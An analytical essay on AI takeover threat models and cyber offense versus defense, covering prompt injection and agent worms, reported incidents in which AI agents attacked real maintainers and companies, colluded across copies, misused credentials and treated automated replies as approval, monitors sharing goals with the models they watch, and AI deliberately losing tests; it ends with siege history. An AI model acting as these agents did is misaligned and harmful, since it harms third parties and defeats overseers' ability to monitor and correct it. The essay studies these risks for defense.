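Defensive AI will reach some organizations years before others, and how much this matters depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose there are 1,000 power companies, and an AI has a 50 percent chance of breaking into each unprotected one and a 0.1 percent chance of breaking into each protected one. If the chances are independent, the results are:

| Companies with protection | Chance the AI gets into at least one | Companies it can expect to get into |
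|---|---|---|
| 950 | Over 99.9% | 26 |
| 990 | Over 99.9% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |

Protecting 40 more companies cuts the expected number of break-ins by about three quarters but barely changes the chance that the AI breaks into at least one company. If the AI needs only one break-in, it has a better than even chance of succeeding even when all 1,000 companies are protected. If it has to black out half the country, it fails in every row of the table.

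The figures assume that one break-in doesn't lead to another. If the companies share a supplier or a network, the AI might get into the weakest company and reach the rest from there. Its chance of causing a nationwide blackout would then be much closer to the middle column than the table shows.

Average protection matters most when an attack must reach many targets to succeed. Whether an airborne disease spreads or dies out depends on how much transmission people prevent overall, so a few buildings without air filters don't decide the outcome. Similarly, an AI that needs millions of hijacked computers to run copies of itself has one fewer to use each time someone repairs a computer.

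The least protected party matters most when an AI needs only one success. An AI that wants a dangerous virus needs only one laboratory willing or careless enough to make it. An AI in hiding needs only one data center whose owner doesn't check what customers are running, and it can be in the country with the least money for security. Helping the typical laboratory or data center does little to prevent either. Governments would have to make sure that every laboratory and data center meets a minimum standard, or that those below it can't do much harm, for example by having suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders.

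The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that trying to stop AI from spreading is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defenses across society. This argument is strong when the average level of protection is what matters. But if an attacker needs to succeed only once, society also depends on the weakest of its distributed defenses, and a chokepoint such as DNA screening may be an easier place to stop the attack.

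Whether a takeover succeeds may depend most on the best-protected party. A misaligned AI that controls every poorly defended country still has to deal with the others, and one government or company with trustworthy AI, its own computing power and working communications might be able to defeat it. The AI could get started by finding one weak target, but to keep control it has to leave no opponent strong enough to take it back. So there is a case for giving the best defensive AI to a few capable governments early, even though that widens the gap between them and everyone else. The case is weaker if the AI can use poorly defended places to coerce well-defended governments, for instance by making a virus in an unprotected laboratory and threatening to release it.

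## Deployed AI as a target and a route of attack

A water utility that installs defensive AI to repair flaws in its control software must give the AI permission to change that software. An attacker who takes control of the AI gains that permission too. The takeover threshold $T(s_t)$ can therefore fall as AI spreads, even if the AI does its repairs well.

Deploying AI creates some weaknesses that help any attacker and others that help only a misaligned AI. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its safeguards for Astra, which have to cover both misuse by people and unauthorized actions by the model.

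### Agents with credentials

An AI agent works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. To do office work, it needs the credentials an employee would use, such as passwords and access keys. Companies have very quickly become willing to hand these over. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services is now routine, though the company would have refused outright a year earlier.

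Any attacker who hijacks a deployed AI agent can reach everything the agent's credentials give access to. A misaligned AI benefits more than other attackers because it may already be the agent, in which case it doesn't need to break in and only has to avoid being noticed.

Attackers can hijack an agent without stealing its credentials. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it doesn't reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or a web page, for example, so that an agent reading it will follow them. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on the AI coding assistant Cline that began this way. The attack installed OpenClaw, an AI agent, with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

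Anyone who can get text in front of an AI agent, including another AI, can try to give it instructions. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all on the live Internet and aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. It also tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them, and it left behind accounts and notes that later agents found and used.

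The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July, but nobody noticed it until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. UK AISI then stopped every run within an hour. It says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, which a busier maintainer might not have shown.

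The incident is limited evidence about takeover. Mythos 5 was trying to solve the exercise, and UK AISI cannot yet say when the model understood that the people were real. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents Internet access, so they did not break out of their sandboxes, as Scientific American points out. UK AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to OpenAI, the instructions named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the Internet. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible within the rules, although Mythos 5 misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed.

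Hijacked agents could also hijack others. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks personal AI assistants supply the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next. The ingredients are text that hijacks an agent and an agent that passes the text on by email or in a shared document. Suppose each hijacked assistant sends the text to 20 others. If 10 percent of them obey, each hijacking causes two more on average, and the worm spreads. If better training reduces this to 4 percent, each causes only 0.8, and the worm dies out. Modest improvements in resisting prompt injection could therefore stop a worm, as long as attackers don't find text that works better.

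### The same model in many organizations

If most assistants run the same model, text that hijacks one will probably hijack most of the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 organizations rely on AI, that each model in use has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and that an attacker can take over every organization whose model has one. If the chances are independent, the results are:

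| Models in use | Organizations the attacker gets, on average | Chance that it gets at least half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 different models | 10 | Practically zero |
| Four models, each in 250 organizations | 10 | 0.06% |
| One model | 10 | 1% |

Criminals who want to extort money from a few hospitals can expect to do about equally well in every row. An AI that wants to take over the world needs far more than ten organizations, so shared models help it much more than they help the criminals. The figure for four models is probably too low, because companies that train AI in similar ways may produce similar flaws.

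Outsiders can look for flaws that all copies of a model share. UK AISI (2026) described an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, and said the technique works against the best-defended systems. But a misaligned AI doesn't need a jailbreak if the flaw is in its copies' shared goals.

The July breach of Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of how copies behave together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, was published in August by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700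 took part in the attack. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the Internet and shared them with the rest.

About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased model, and nearly all the others were GPT-5.6 Sol. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, but believed it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others. The investigators think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved what the group did, and checking each agent separately would have missed what they could do together.

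The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, because many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The breach does not show that they were trying to gain lasting control of anything, and activity fell sharply once many of their runs had ended. According to an OpenAI researcher, the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the high rate of joining the attack may not apply to every group of copies. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have joined in something much more harmful.

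Shared models also help defenders. When a developer corrects a flaw in a model that it runs on its own servers, all its customers can have the correction the same day, while a utility might take months to repair its own software. Sharing therefore works well when the developer finds the flaw before an attacker does. Fast correction doesn't help if the flaw is misalignment that the developer can't detect.

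### A shared contractor

AI companies also rely on the same suppliers. In August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the other company's internal systems. Willison quotes a Meta statement blaming the model's Internet access on a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company.

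Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. Willison notes that Irregular had been involved in similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. So four competing developers depended on one contractor, and mistakes in its tests could release models from any of them.

A mistake of this kind does little for an ordinary criminal, who still doesn't control the model. It helps an AI that will use the access without permission, which can happen before the public knows the model exists. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) made this point in a letter warning Meta about the risks of using unreleased models internally, particularly with reduced safeguards.

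These incidents fall far short of takeover. Breaking into a few companies during a hacking test is much easier than keeping control of them while their owners and the police try to remove the intruder.

Such behavior extends beyond one contractor. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. The rate of such incidents is unknown because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident.

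### When people cannot switch the AI off

A hospital that has let AI check its drug orders for five years may no longer have enough staff who can check them by hand. An attacker who disables the AI can then do more damage or demand a larger ransom. Dependence helps a misaligned AI in a second way, because it makes switching the AI off, the most direct defense, more harmful to the hospital.

Suppose that people think an AI is misaligned with probability $p$. If they are right, leaving it on will cost them $L$. Switching it off costs $c$ whether they are right or not. They should switch it off if

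$$p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If $L$ is 1,000 and staff can easily do the AI's work, $c$ might be 10, and a 1 percent suspicion is enough to justify acting. If the hospital can barely run without the AI, $c$ might be 300, and people should wait until they are 30 percent sure. An AI that its users depend on can therefore arouse much more suspicion before they act, so it needs less skill at deception to take over.

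The investigators of the Hugging Face breach faced a mild version of this problem. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, even though copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI. The investigators did not notice Sol lying to them, but they could not rule out that it had, partly because reading the transcripts might have made colluding with the other agents more salient to it. They found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and made mistakes that they believe a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided.

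When the defensive system is a copy of the misaligned model, the misaligned AI has an advantage that human criminals lack. Criminals can fool or hijack a monitor, but they can't count on it to share their goals. A misaligned AI might be able to count on its copy to do so, even without contacting it first. The copy would only have to fail to report what it sees, which is easier than withholding a new defensive technology. Tests against other attackers wouldn't reveal this weakness, since a monitor that catches 95 percent of attacks by criminals might catch none by another copy of the same model.

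Defenders can reduce this risk by using a monitor from another developer, but experiments have found models protecting models from competing developers. Keeping some people who can inspect the records themselves would also help, though they could read only a small sample of what 1,200 agents write.

### Can careful deployment remove more weaknesses than it adds?

Supporters of wide deployment can reply that these are engineering problems, and that a well-built system closes more routes of attack than it opens. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying agents into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It says that safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage only grows as agents become more capable and get more access. It also says that the benefits lost by not using agents are now large enough to favor adoption, provided that companies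 can make the products safe.

Tests suggest that newer models fail less often in ordinary work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and significantly less likely to take destructive actions in realistic workplace settings. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on its own coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks (about one in 1,600) and 73 for Sol (about one in 740). The flagged behavior included misuse of a service's credentials.

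UK AISI found the opposite trend when it gave models hacking challenges in a simulated environment and looked for supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra still did so occasionally after UK AISI changed the instructions to explicitly limit the test to certain local systems.

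Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If a company automates its approvals to save time, an agent's requests for permission would give it little protection.

UK AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The true rates could also be higher, since *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) notes that some runs ran out of budget before completing the attack. No real software was at risk, and an unauthorized attack made to solve a challenge is not an attempt at takeover.

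OpenAI's figures and UK AISI's can both be right. Astra may behave better than Sol on ordinary tasks and worse on hard ones, where it can also finish an attack that Sol would have to abandon. Ordinary tasks are the better guide for deciding whether to let Astra edit a website, but hard ones matter more for takeover, because a misaligned AI would need only a few successes in unusual situations.

These figures don't show whether deploying AI removes more weaknesses than it adds. AI has removed many, including the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in one version of Firefox. But nobody seems to have published a count, for the same group of organizations, of both the flaws AI removed and the new routes of attack it introduced. Such a count would also be hard to interpret, since one agent with an administrator's password may matter more than 271 browser flaws.

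### When more deployment is a net loss

An organization that considers only itself should deploy AI if this lowers its total risk. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of a serious break-in each year. Using AI to repair its systems reduces this to 2 percent, but adds a 2 percent chance that the AI is misaligned or that someone hijacks it. The total risk falls to about 4 percent.

If 1,000 organizations make this decision and choose the same model, each is safer, but there is now a 2 percent chance that they all fail together. If the old break-ins were independent, that chance was practically zero before. The same deployment can therefore protect people from crime and make takeover easier.

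In reality organizations already have flaws in common, because they use the same operating systems and network equipment, and AI can help repair those too. Let $u_0$ be the chance that an attacker gains control of most critical systems at once through ordinary software, and let $u_1$ be that chance after AI has helped with repairs. Let $q$ be the chance that an attacker, or the AI itself, gains control of them through the AI. If these chances are small, more deployment is a net loss for defenders against takeover when

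$$q > u_0 - u_1.$$

For example, if repairs reduce the chance of losing everything through ordinary software from 3 percent to 0.5 percent, deployment is worthwhile only if it adds less than 2.5 percentage points of risk through the AI. Nobody can estimate these numbers well. When the risk comes from misalignment, $q$ depends on how likely the model is to be misaligned, which tests can't yet establish.

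New weaknesses can also matter more than new strengths, because the easiest route sets the takeover threshold. On the invented scale from before, the easiest route was through disease and robots, which required 140, while the route through persuasion and computers required 150. If AI repairs raise the requirement for computers from 150 to 180, the overall threshold stays at 140. If AI agents already administer the computers and the requirement falls to 100, the hardest step on the second route becomes persuading officials, which requires 120, so the overall threshold drops to 120.

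The permissions people give an AI therefore matter more than how many organizations use it. A model that searches source code for flaws and sends its findings to a programmer adds little to $q$, because it needs no access to working systems and the programmer can reject a bad repair. An agent that can change the settings of a national power grid without approval adds a lot, and more if every country uses the same agent. Grid operators could still use AI to find flaws in their software while keeping the controls and the staff who know how to use them out of its reach.

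## Testing AI attackers against AI-assisted defenders

Researchers can partly test whether an AI would get past defenders who also use AI by putting both on the same network and seeing who wins. But many tests of AI hacking are static, meaning that the AI attacks computers with no active defender. Nobody watches the logs, repairs flaws or disconnects machines during the attack. These tests measure the AI against a fixed baseline that is easier than many real networks, which people or software monitor.

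### A simulated company with nobody on guard

In UK AISI's static test "The Last Ones", an AI has to copy sensitive data out of a protected database inside a simulated company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The AI has to survey the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials and move from one machine to the next. UK AISI estimates the whole attack would take people 20 hours.

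UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that in May a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that no model had done that before.

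Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance would split their nine successes three to six, or more unevenly, about 37 percent of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The scores also depend on the token budget. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit.

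UK AISI says its networks lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. This matters a lot in a long attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 1 percent chance of alerting someone who then throws the attacker out. An AI that always finishes the static test would then finish only 72 percent of the time ($0.99^{32}$). If the chance were 5 percent per step, it would finish 19 percent of the time. Its static score would be 100 percent in both cases, so that score doesn't show how likely an attacker is to be caught.

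UK AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. It can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. UK AISI plans to include active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks in future tests, and The Decoder reported in May that the institute was building tests with active defenses. Ghanem had already explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that the usual hacking puzzles represent defensive monitoring poorly.

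UK AISI has also tried frontier models as defenders. Over two weeks, its staff used several to look for misconfigurations in a test copy of its own research platform. AISI reports finding and fixing several misconfigurations, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. This shows that the models can help with a real, defended system. Measuring how much harder the platform became to attack would require attacking it before and after the repairs.

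### Twenty-three matches between copies of one model

In an attack-and-defense contest, each team gets an identical vulnerable computer, which it must protect while breaking into the other team's. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 such matches of 15 minutes each on the training platform Hack The Box. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agents had full administrative access to their machines, while the attacking agents had only a network address.

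The 23 matches produced 46 results for each role. Which role did better depends on what counts as success:

| Result | Teams out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the other machine | 13 (28%) |
| Attacker captures the file that proves access to a user's account | 6 (13%) |
| Attacker captures the file that proves full control | 1 (2%) |
| Defender fixes at least one flaw | 25 (54%) |
| Defender fixes a flaw and keeps every service running | 11 (24%) |
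| Defender does both and the attacker never gets in | 7 (15%) |

If any fix counts as a success, defenders did significantly better than attackers. The difference disappears if the service also has to keep running, because the defending agents often broke something else, such as the remote login settings, while making repairs. Balassone and colleagues take these results as evidence against the view that AI inherently favors attackers.

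But the comparison uses a strict standard for defense and a lenient one for attack. If attackers have to gain full control, defenders win again, by 7 to 1. The 46 results are also too few to show that the roles are equally hard. When defenders have to keep their services running, the data are compatible with anything from a 14-point advantage for defense to a 22-point advantage for attack.

In the published results, attackers got in on 8 of the 25 occasions when the other team had fixed something during the match, and on 5 of the 21 when it had fixed nothing. These results show no sign that fixing one flaw helped keep attackers out. Some machines probably had obvious flaws that both sides found, and some fixes may have come after the attacker was already inside.

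Twelve of the matches were draws, most often because neither side captured anything. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Two of the seven researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents.

### Finding, exploiting and fixing the same flaws

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, tested attack and defense separately, on the same flaws. They rebuilt 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. For each flaw, an AI agent had up to three attempts at each of three tasks:

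- Find a flaw without being told about it, and write a working attack that uses it.
- Write a working attack after reading a description of the flaw.
- Fix the flaw after reading a description of it.

A fix counts only if a known attack on the flaw now fails and the software still passes its tests. In one of the 25 systems, any user could delete another organization's projects. A successful fix added a single condition that checked which organization owned the project. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge also required patched programs to keep working.

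Two of the models ran both in a commercial coding tool and in a simpler agent that the researchers had built:

| Model and software | Finds | Exploits | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 in Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| OpenAI o3 in the researchers' agent | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the researchers' agent | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

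Both models seem much better at defense than attack in the commercial tools, but are slightly better at attack in the researchers' agent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial tools help with editing code, which is most of what a fix requires. Codex CLI with o3 also refused for safety reasons 14 percent of the time, which may have lowered its attack score.

The 90 percent figure also applies only to flaws that somebody has already found. An agent that finds 12.5 percent of flaws and can fix 90 percent of those will fix about 11 percent of all flaws when it starts with no information. An attacker that also starts with no information will get working attacks for 12.5 percent, because the finding task requires a working attack. Defenders therefore lose their large advantage when both sides have to find the flaws themselves.

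These models date from early 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are out of date. The design is still useful because each flaw serves as its own comparison. It has no live opponent, though, so it can't show whether an attacker or a defender would get to a flaw first.

### Defenders who pull the plug

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran the same attacks with and without AI defenders. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and it had an hour to capture as many flags (files that prove access) as it could. These are the results with Opus 4.6 defending too, on a network of 6 computers and one of 30:

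| Defense | Flags lost, 6 computers | Cost of defense | Flags lost, 30 computers | Cost of defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | – | 20 of 30 | – |
| One agent on one computer | 4 of 6 | $10.39 | 18 to 21 of 30 | About $2 |
| One agent on every computer | 0 of 6 | $11 | 0 of 30 | $63 |
| One agent with control of every computer | 0 of 6 | $2.81 | 0 of 30 | $1.31 |

Guarding a single computer achieved little on the larger network, because the attacker could use the same flaw on nine other web servers. An agent with permission to change every computer stopped the attack completely and cost less, so the defender's permissions mattered more than its spending.

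However, the scoring overstates the defenders' success in two ways. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit an agent guarding one database with 33 percent success because the attacker missed 10 of the 30 flags, but the attacker also missed 10 when nobody was defending. On the larger network, the defenders that lost no flags blocked connections to every server, which shut out legitimate users too. Under BountyBench's rule, that would be a failure. It might still be the right response to an attempted takeover, if people can manage without the servers until they have dealt with the attacker.

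The researchers repeated the defense with alias2-mini, a smaller model that organizations can run on their own machines. It captured none of the 164 flags across eight networks when attacking, but when defending it matched Opus 4.6 or came within one flag of it in every arrangement. This suggests that defenders don't need all of the attacker's abilities, at least when they are locking down computers they already control.

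The smaller model, Alias2-mini, did much worse on a more realistic company network of about 20 machines. Defenders had a 30-minute head start, administrative passwords and a map of the network. Opus 4.6 reduced the number of machines lost by 45 percent and slowed the attacker to a third of its speed. Alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but it didn't change the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker it faced took 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender.

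On a military exercise network, the attacker took all 16 machines when there was no defender but none when a defender was present. Security measures already in place contributed to the defender's success. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and others work for the company that supplied the realistic networks.

### Who blocked the attack?

Companies that use AI for defense will mostly use it together with commercial security products, which increasingly make decisions automatically. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small security model from Cisco choose settings for one such product, Microsoft Defender XDR, on a test network of eight computers. After each round of changes, an automated attacker called NodeZero tried to break in.

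Across all the attacks, the logs recorded 4,758 blocked actions. Only 51 of these came from settings that the models had chosen, and the rest came from Microsoft's own automation. Cisco's model had nearly twice as many blocks as Claude overall (3,134 to 1,624), but Claude had more from the chosen settings (30 to 21). Both counts are weak evidence of which network was safer, especially since one of the settings that the models usually chose reacted mostly to ordinary Windows activity.

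Microsoft's automation also changed during the experiment. Before either model had changed anything, the automation blocked 111 actions in one attack and 991 in another two days later. Prinos and Brush, who work for the company that makes NodeZero, recommend reporting the AI's contribution and the product's side by side. Otherwise, researchers could mistake an update to the product for an improvement in the AI.

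### What a relative test should report

The tests above give one or two points each on what should be a whole grid, with several attackers facing several defenders. Let $P(a, d, b)$ be the chance that attacker $a$ succeeds against defenders who use model $d$ and spend $b$ dollars. A relative test should report at least:

- the attacker's success rate against defenders of different strengths, from none at all to the newest AI with a well-trained staff
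- how much defenders must spend to halve the attacker's success rate
- how long defenders take to detect the attack, and how long the attacker takes to reach its goal
- the attacker's success rate when the defender's model is one generation older.

Every figure should come from runs in which the defended services kept working, or else say how often they didn't.

The spending needed to halve the attacker's success, $b_{1/2}$, satisfies

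$$P(a, d, b_{1/2}) = \tfrac{1}{2} P(a, d, 0).$$

Researchers could then double the attacker's budget and measure $b_{1/2}$ again. A rise from $100 to $150 would mean that extra spending on both sides helps the defenders, while a rise to $400 would mean that it helps the attackers. $b_{1/2}$ means little without a description of what the defender is allowed to do. On the 6-computer network, $10.39 bought less than a halving under one set of permitted actions, while $2.81 bought complete protection under another.

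Time to detection is easy to misread. Alias2-mini detected the attacker quickly but still lost almost everything, so researchers need to report whether the defender's response worked. They also need their own record of what the attacker did and when, because security logs can be imprecise about timing. Microsoft's logs combine some kinds of repeated blocked actions into one entry an hour, and Prinos and Brush found that the times of these entries were typically 8 to 24 minutes off from the nearest matching attack.

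When testers swap in an older defending model to measure how much a capability lead helps the attacker, they have to give it the same tools, permissions and budget as the newer model. Otherwise, differences in those could also affect the result.

Researchers need about 40 runs of an attacker against each defender to reliably detect a fall in its success rate from 60 to 30 percent. A grid of four attackers and four defenders would therefore take 640 runs. A long run with Opus 4.6 cost UK AISI roughly $85. At that price, running the attackers would cost about $54,000, which an AI company or a government institute can easily afford. Even if an attacker failed in all 40 runs against a defender, its true success rate could be as high as about 7 percent, which would get it into about 70 of 1,000 similar networks.

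Testers also have to keep replacing the defenders. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) sets an AI attacker against five coordinated AI defenders in a simulated company network. The defenders use the strongest published defensive method for that simulation, so the test is demanding now. If attackers in 2028 still face the same five defenders, the test will have become another fixed baseline. Recording the defenders' model and date would keep readers from mistaking old defenders for current ones. It would also show which year's defenses a target had when it was called "hardened", the term OpenAI's framework uses.

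The following table, with invented numbers, shows how far the measures can diverge. Each year brings a new attacker and a new defender:

| Year | Success with no defender | Success against this year's defender | Success against last year's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 24% | – |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 12% | 45% |

The attacker's success rate triples in a static test but halves against current defenders. Both figures are correct, but neither measures the risk to an organization that is always a year behind, which rises from 40 to 45 percent between years 2 and 3. If 70 percent of organizations are a year behind and the rest are up to date, the attacker's average success rate rises only from 34 to 35 percent.

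### What no contest can show about takeover

The attackers in these tests tried to win because people had told them to. A misaligned AI might lose on purpose, so that people would think their defenses were adequate and give it more access. A defender that is a copy of the same model might do its best only in tests. The score wouldn't show either behavior. Better relative measures don't solve this, because they all depend on both sides doing their best.

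The contests also start with the defender holding the administrative passwords, which the attacker has to steal. An AI that a company has put in charge of its network would have those passwords from the start, and its opponents might have to break back in. Researchers could reverse the roles in a test, but they would have to guess how much control people will have given AI by the time an AI attempts a takeover.

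A takeover would also have to last, and a one-hour capture-the-flag exercise doesn't test that. An attacker that captures every flag might still lose control of the machines within a year. A defender that survives the hour might still fail later in the year, for example if the attacker persuades the defender's employer to switch it off.

Test networks leave out the rest of the world, including governments, armies, power plants and anything else an AI might find useful that the testers didn't think to include. Researchers couldn't safely run a test on that scale even if they could build one. UK AISI's exercise in July had only simulated targets, but its agents still went after real people.

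## When defenders adopted the attackers' technology

Many times in history, a society's enemies have gained a powerful new weapon, and the defenders have often ended up using the same technology. These cases let us study the effects over decades, which no test can do. The details that matter for AI are how long defenders took to adopt the technology, what they lost in the meantime, and what happened to those who couldn't afford the new defenses.

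### Cannon and low walls in Italy

Guns reached Europe around 1300, and armies were using them in sieges by the 1330s, but they took more than a century to seriously threaten the strongest walls. By 1453 the Ottomans could fire some 5,000 shots at Constantinople, whose inner wall was up to six meters thick, and they took the city. Charles VIII of France brought the first proper mobile siege guns in Christian Europe to Italy in 1494, when he claimed the throne of Naples (Devereaux, *Collections*, 2021). His guns had wheeled carriages, longer barrels than earlier guns, and pivots that made them easier to aim.

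Charles reached the fortress of Mordano on 19 October. Its defenders might have expected to hold out for weeks or months, but his guns broke through the wall and he sacked it the next day. Florence surrendered soon afterward, and Naples in 1495. According to the University of Oxford's *French invasion of Italy, 1494*, the French destroyed eight of the main strongholds of northern Italy in little over a year, including some that people had thought impregnable.

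Italy's rulers had known about siege guns for over 150 years, and Constantinople had fallen 41 years earlier. But they may not have realized how much more dangerous an army would be once its cannon could keep up with it.

Castle walls were tall to keep out men with ladders. With limited stone, tall walls had to be thin, and thin walls cracked under cannon fire. Italian engineers first patched old castles, but by the first decades of the 1500s they had designed the bastion fort, which had a low, thick bank of earth behind a stone face. The earth absorbed cannonballs. A low wall is easier to climb, so the engineers added bastions, angular platforms that stuck out from the wall and let defenders fire muskets and small cannon along its face at anyone who reached it. The defenders thus had gunpowder weapons like the attackers, but used them mainly to kill soldiers trying to climb the wall.

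This took roughly 10 to 30 years and changed sieges a great deal. The siege of Ostend, begun in 1601, lasted three years. The siege of Breda in 1624 lasted nine months, which was fairly short for a large bastion fortress. Spain's army in Flanders tried for eighty years to subdue the Dutch and largely failed. Attackers could still take a fortress by digging trenches toward it and bringing up their guns, but this was slow and extremely expensive. They had no much better method until there were effective exploding shells. Henry Shrapnel developed his in 1784.

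The new forts came too late to stop Charles. Other powers formed the League of Venice against him in 1495 and fought him to a bloody draw at Fornovo that July, nine months after Mordano. Later the Habsburgs kept the French from making permanent gains. The first defense that worked was therefore an alliance, which was possible because Charles had left several strong opponents undefeated.

Chinese cities needed the new design much less. Their builders often used rammed earth, which has to be thick at the base to be tall, and these walls could already withstand a lot of cannon fire. This is encouraging for defenders who want barriers that work against attacks nobody has thought of yet, although the builders chose their method before cannon existed.

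### Siena had the walls but not the army

An individual nobleman couldn't afford a bastion fort or the large garrison it needed, and even kings could barely afford them. The Spanish crown went bankrupt eight times between 1557 and 1653, mainly because of military spending. Cannon had already made the nobles' castles much less useful for resisting a king, and the new forts didn't restore that protection. Devereaux counts this among several reasons why European states became larger and more centralized between 1450 and 1550.

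The republic of Siena was an intermediate case between the nobles and the kings. Pessina (2022), in *L’organizzazione militare della repubblica di Siena, 1524-1555*, uses the city's financial records to dispute the usual story that Siena ruined itself by building modern fortifications and so contributed to its own fall in 1555. A small earth bastion at Talamone cost 50 scudi in 1526, while a brick or stone one in Siena itself cost 2,000. In 1553 the towns of Chiusi and Montalcino each received 4,000 ducats to modernize their walls. These amounts were not ruinous for Siena, whose treasury spent 70,000 scudi in 1529, its most expensive year on record.

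In April 1554 Siena's ally, the king of France, sent 80,000 scudi to pay soldiers, more than Siena's treasury had spent in all of 1529. The allies then lost their field army at the battle of Marciano, and the French sent no more military help. Siena still held out for almost nine months against a much larger force. Every attempt to take the city failed, but it ran out of food. History of War's *Siege of Siena, January 1553- April 1555* reports that the city expelled 4,400 people in February 1555 to save supplies, and that half of them died outside the walls within eight days. Siena surrendered on 21 April.

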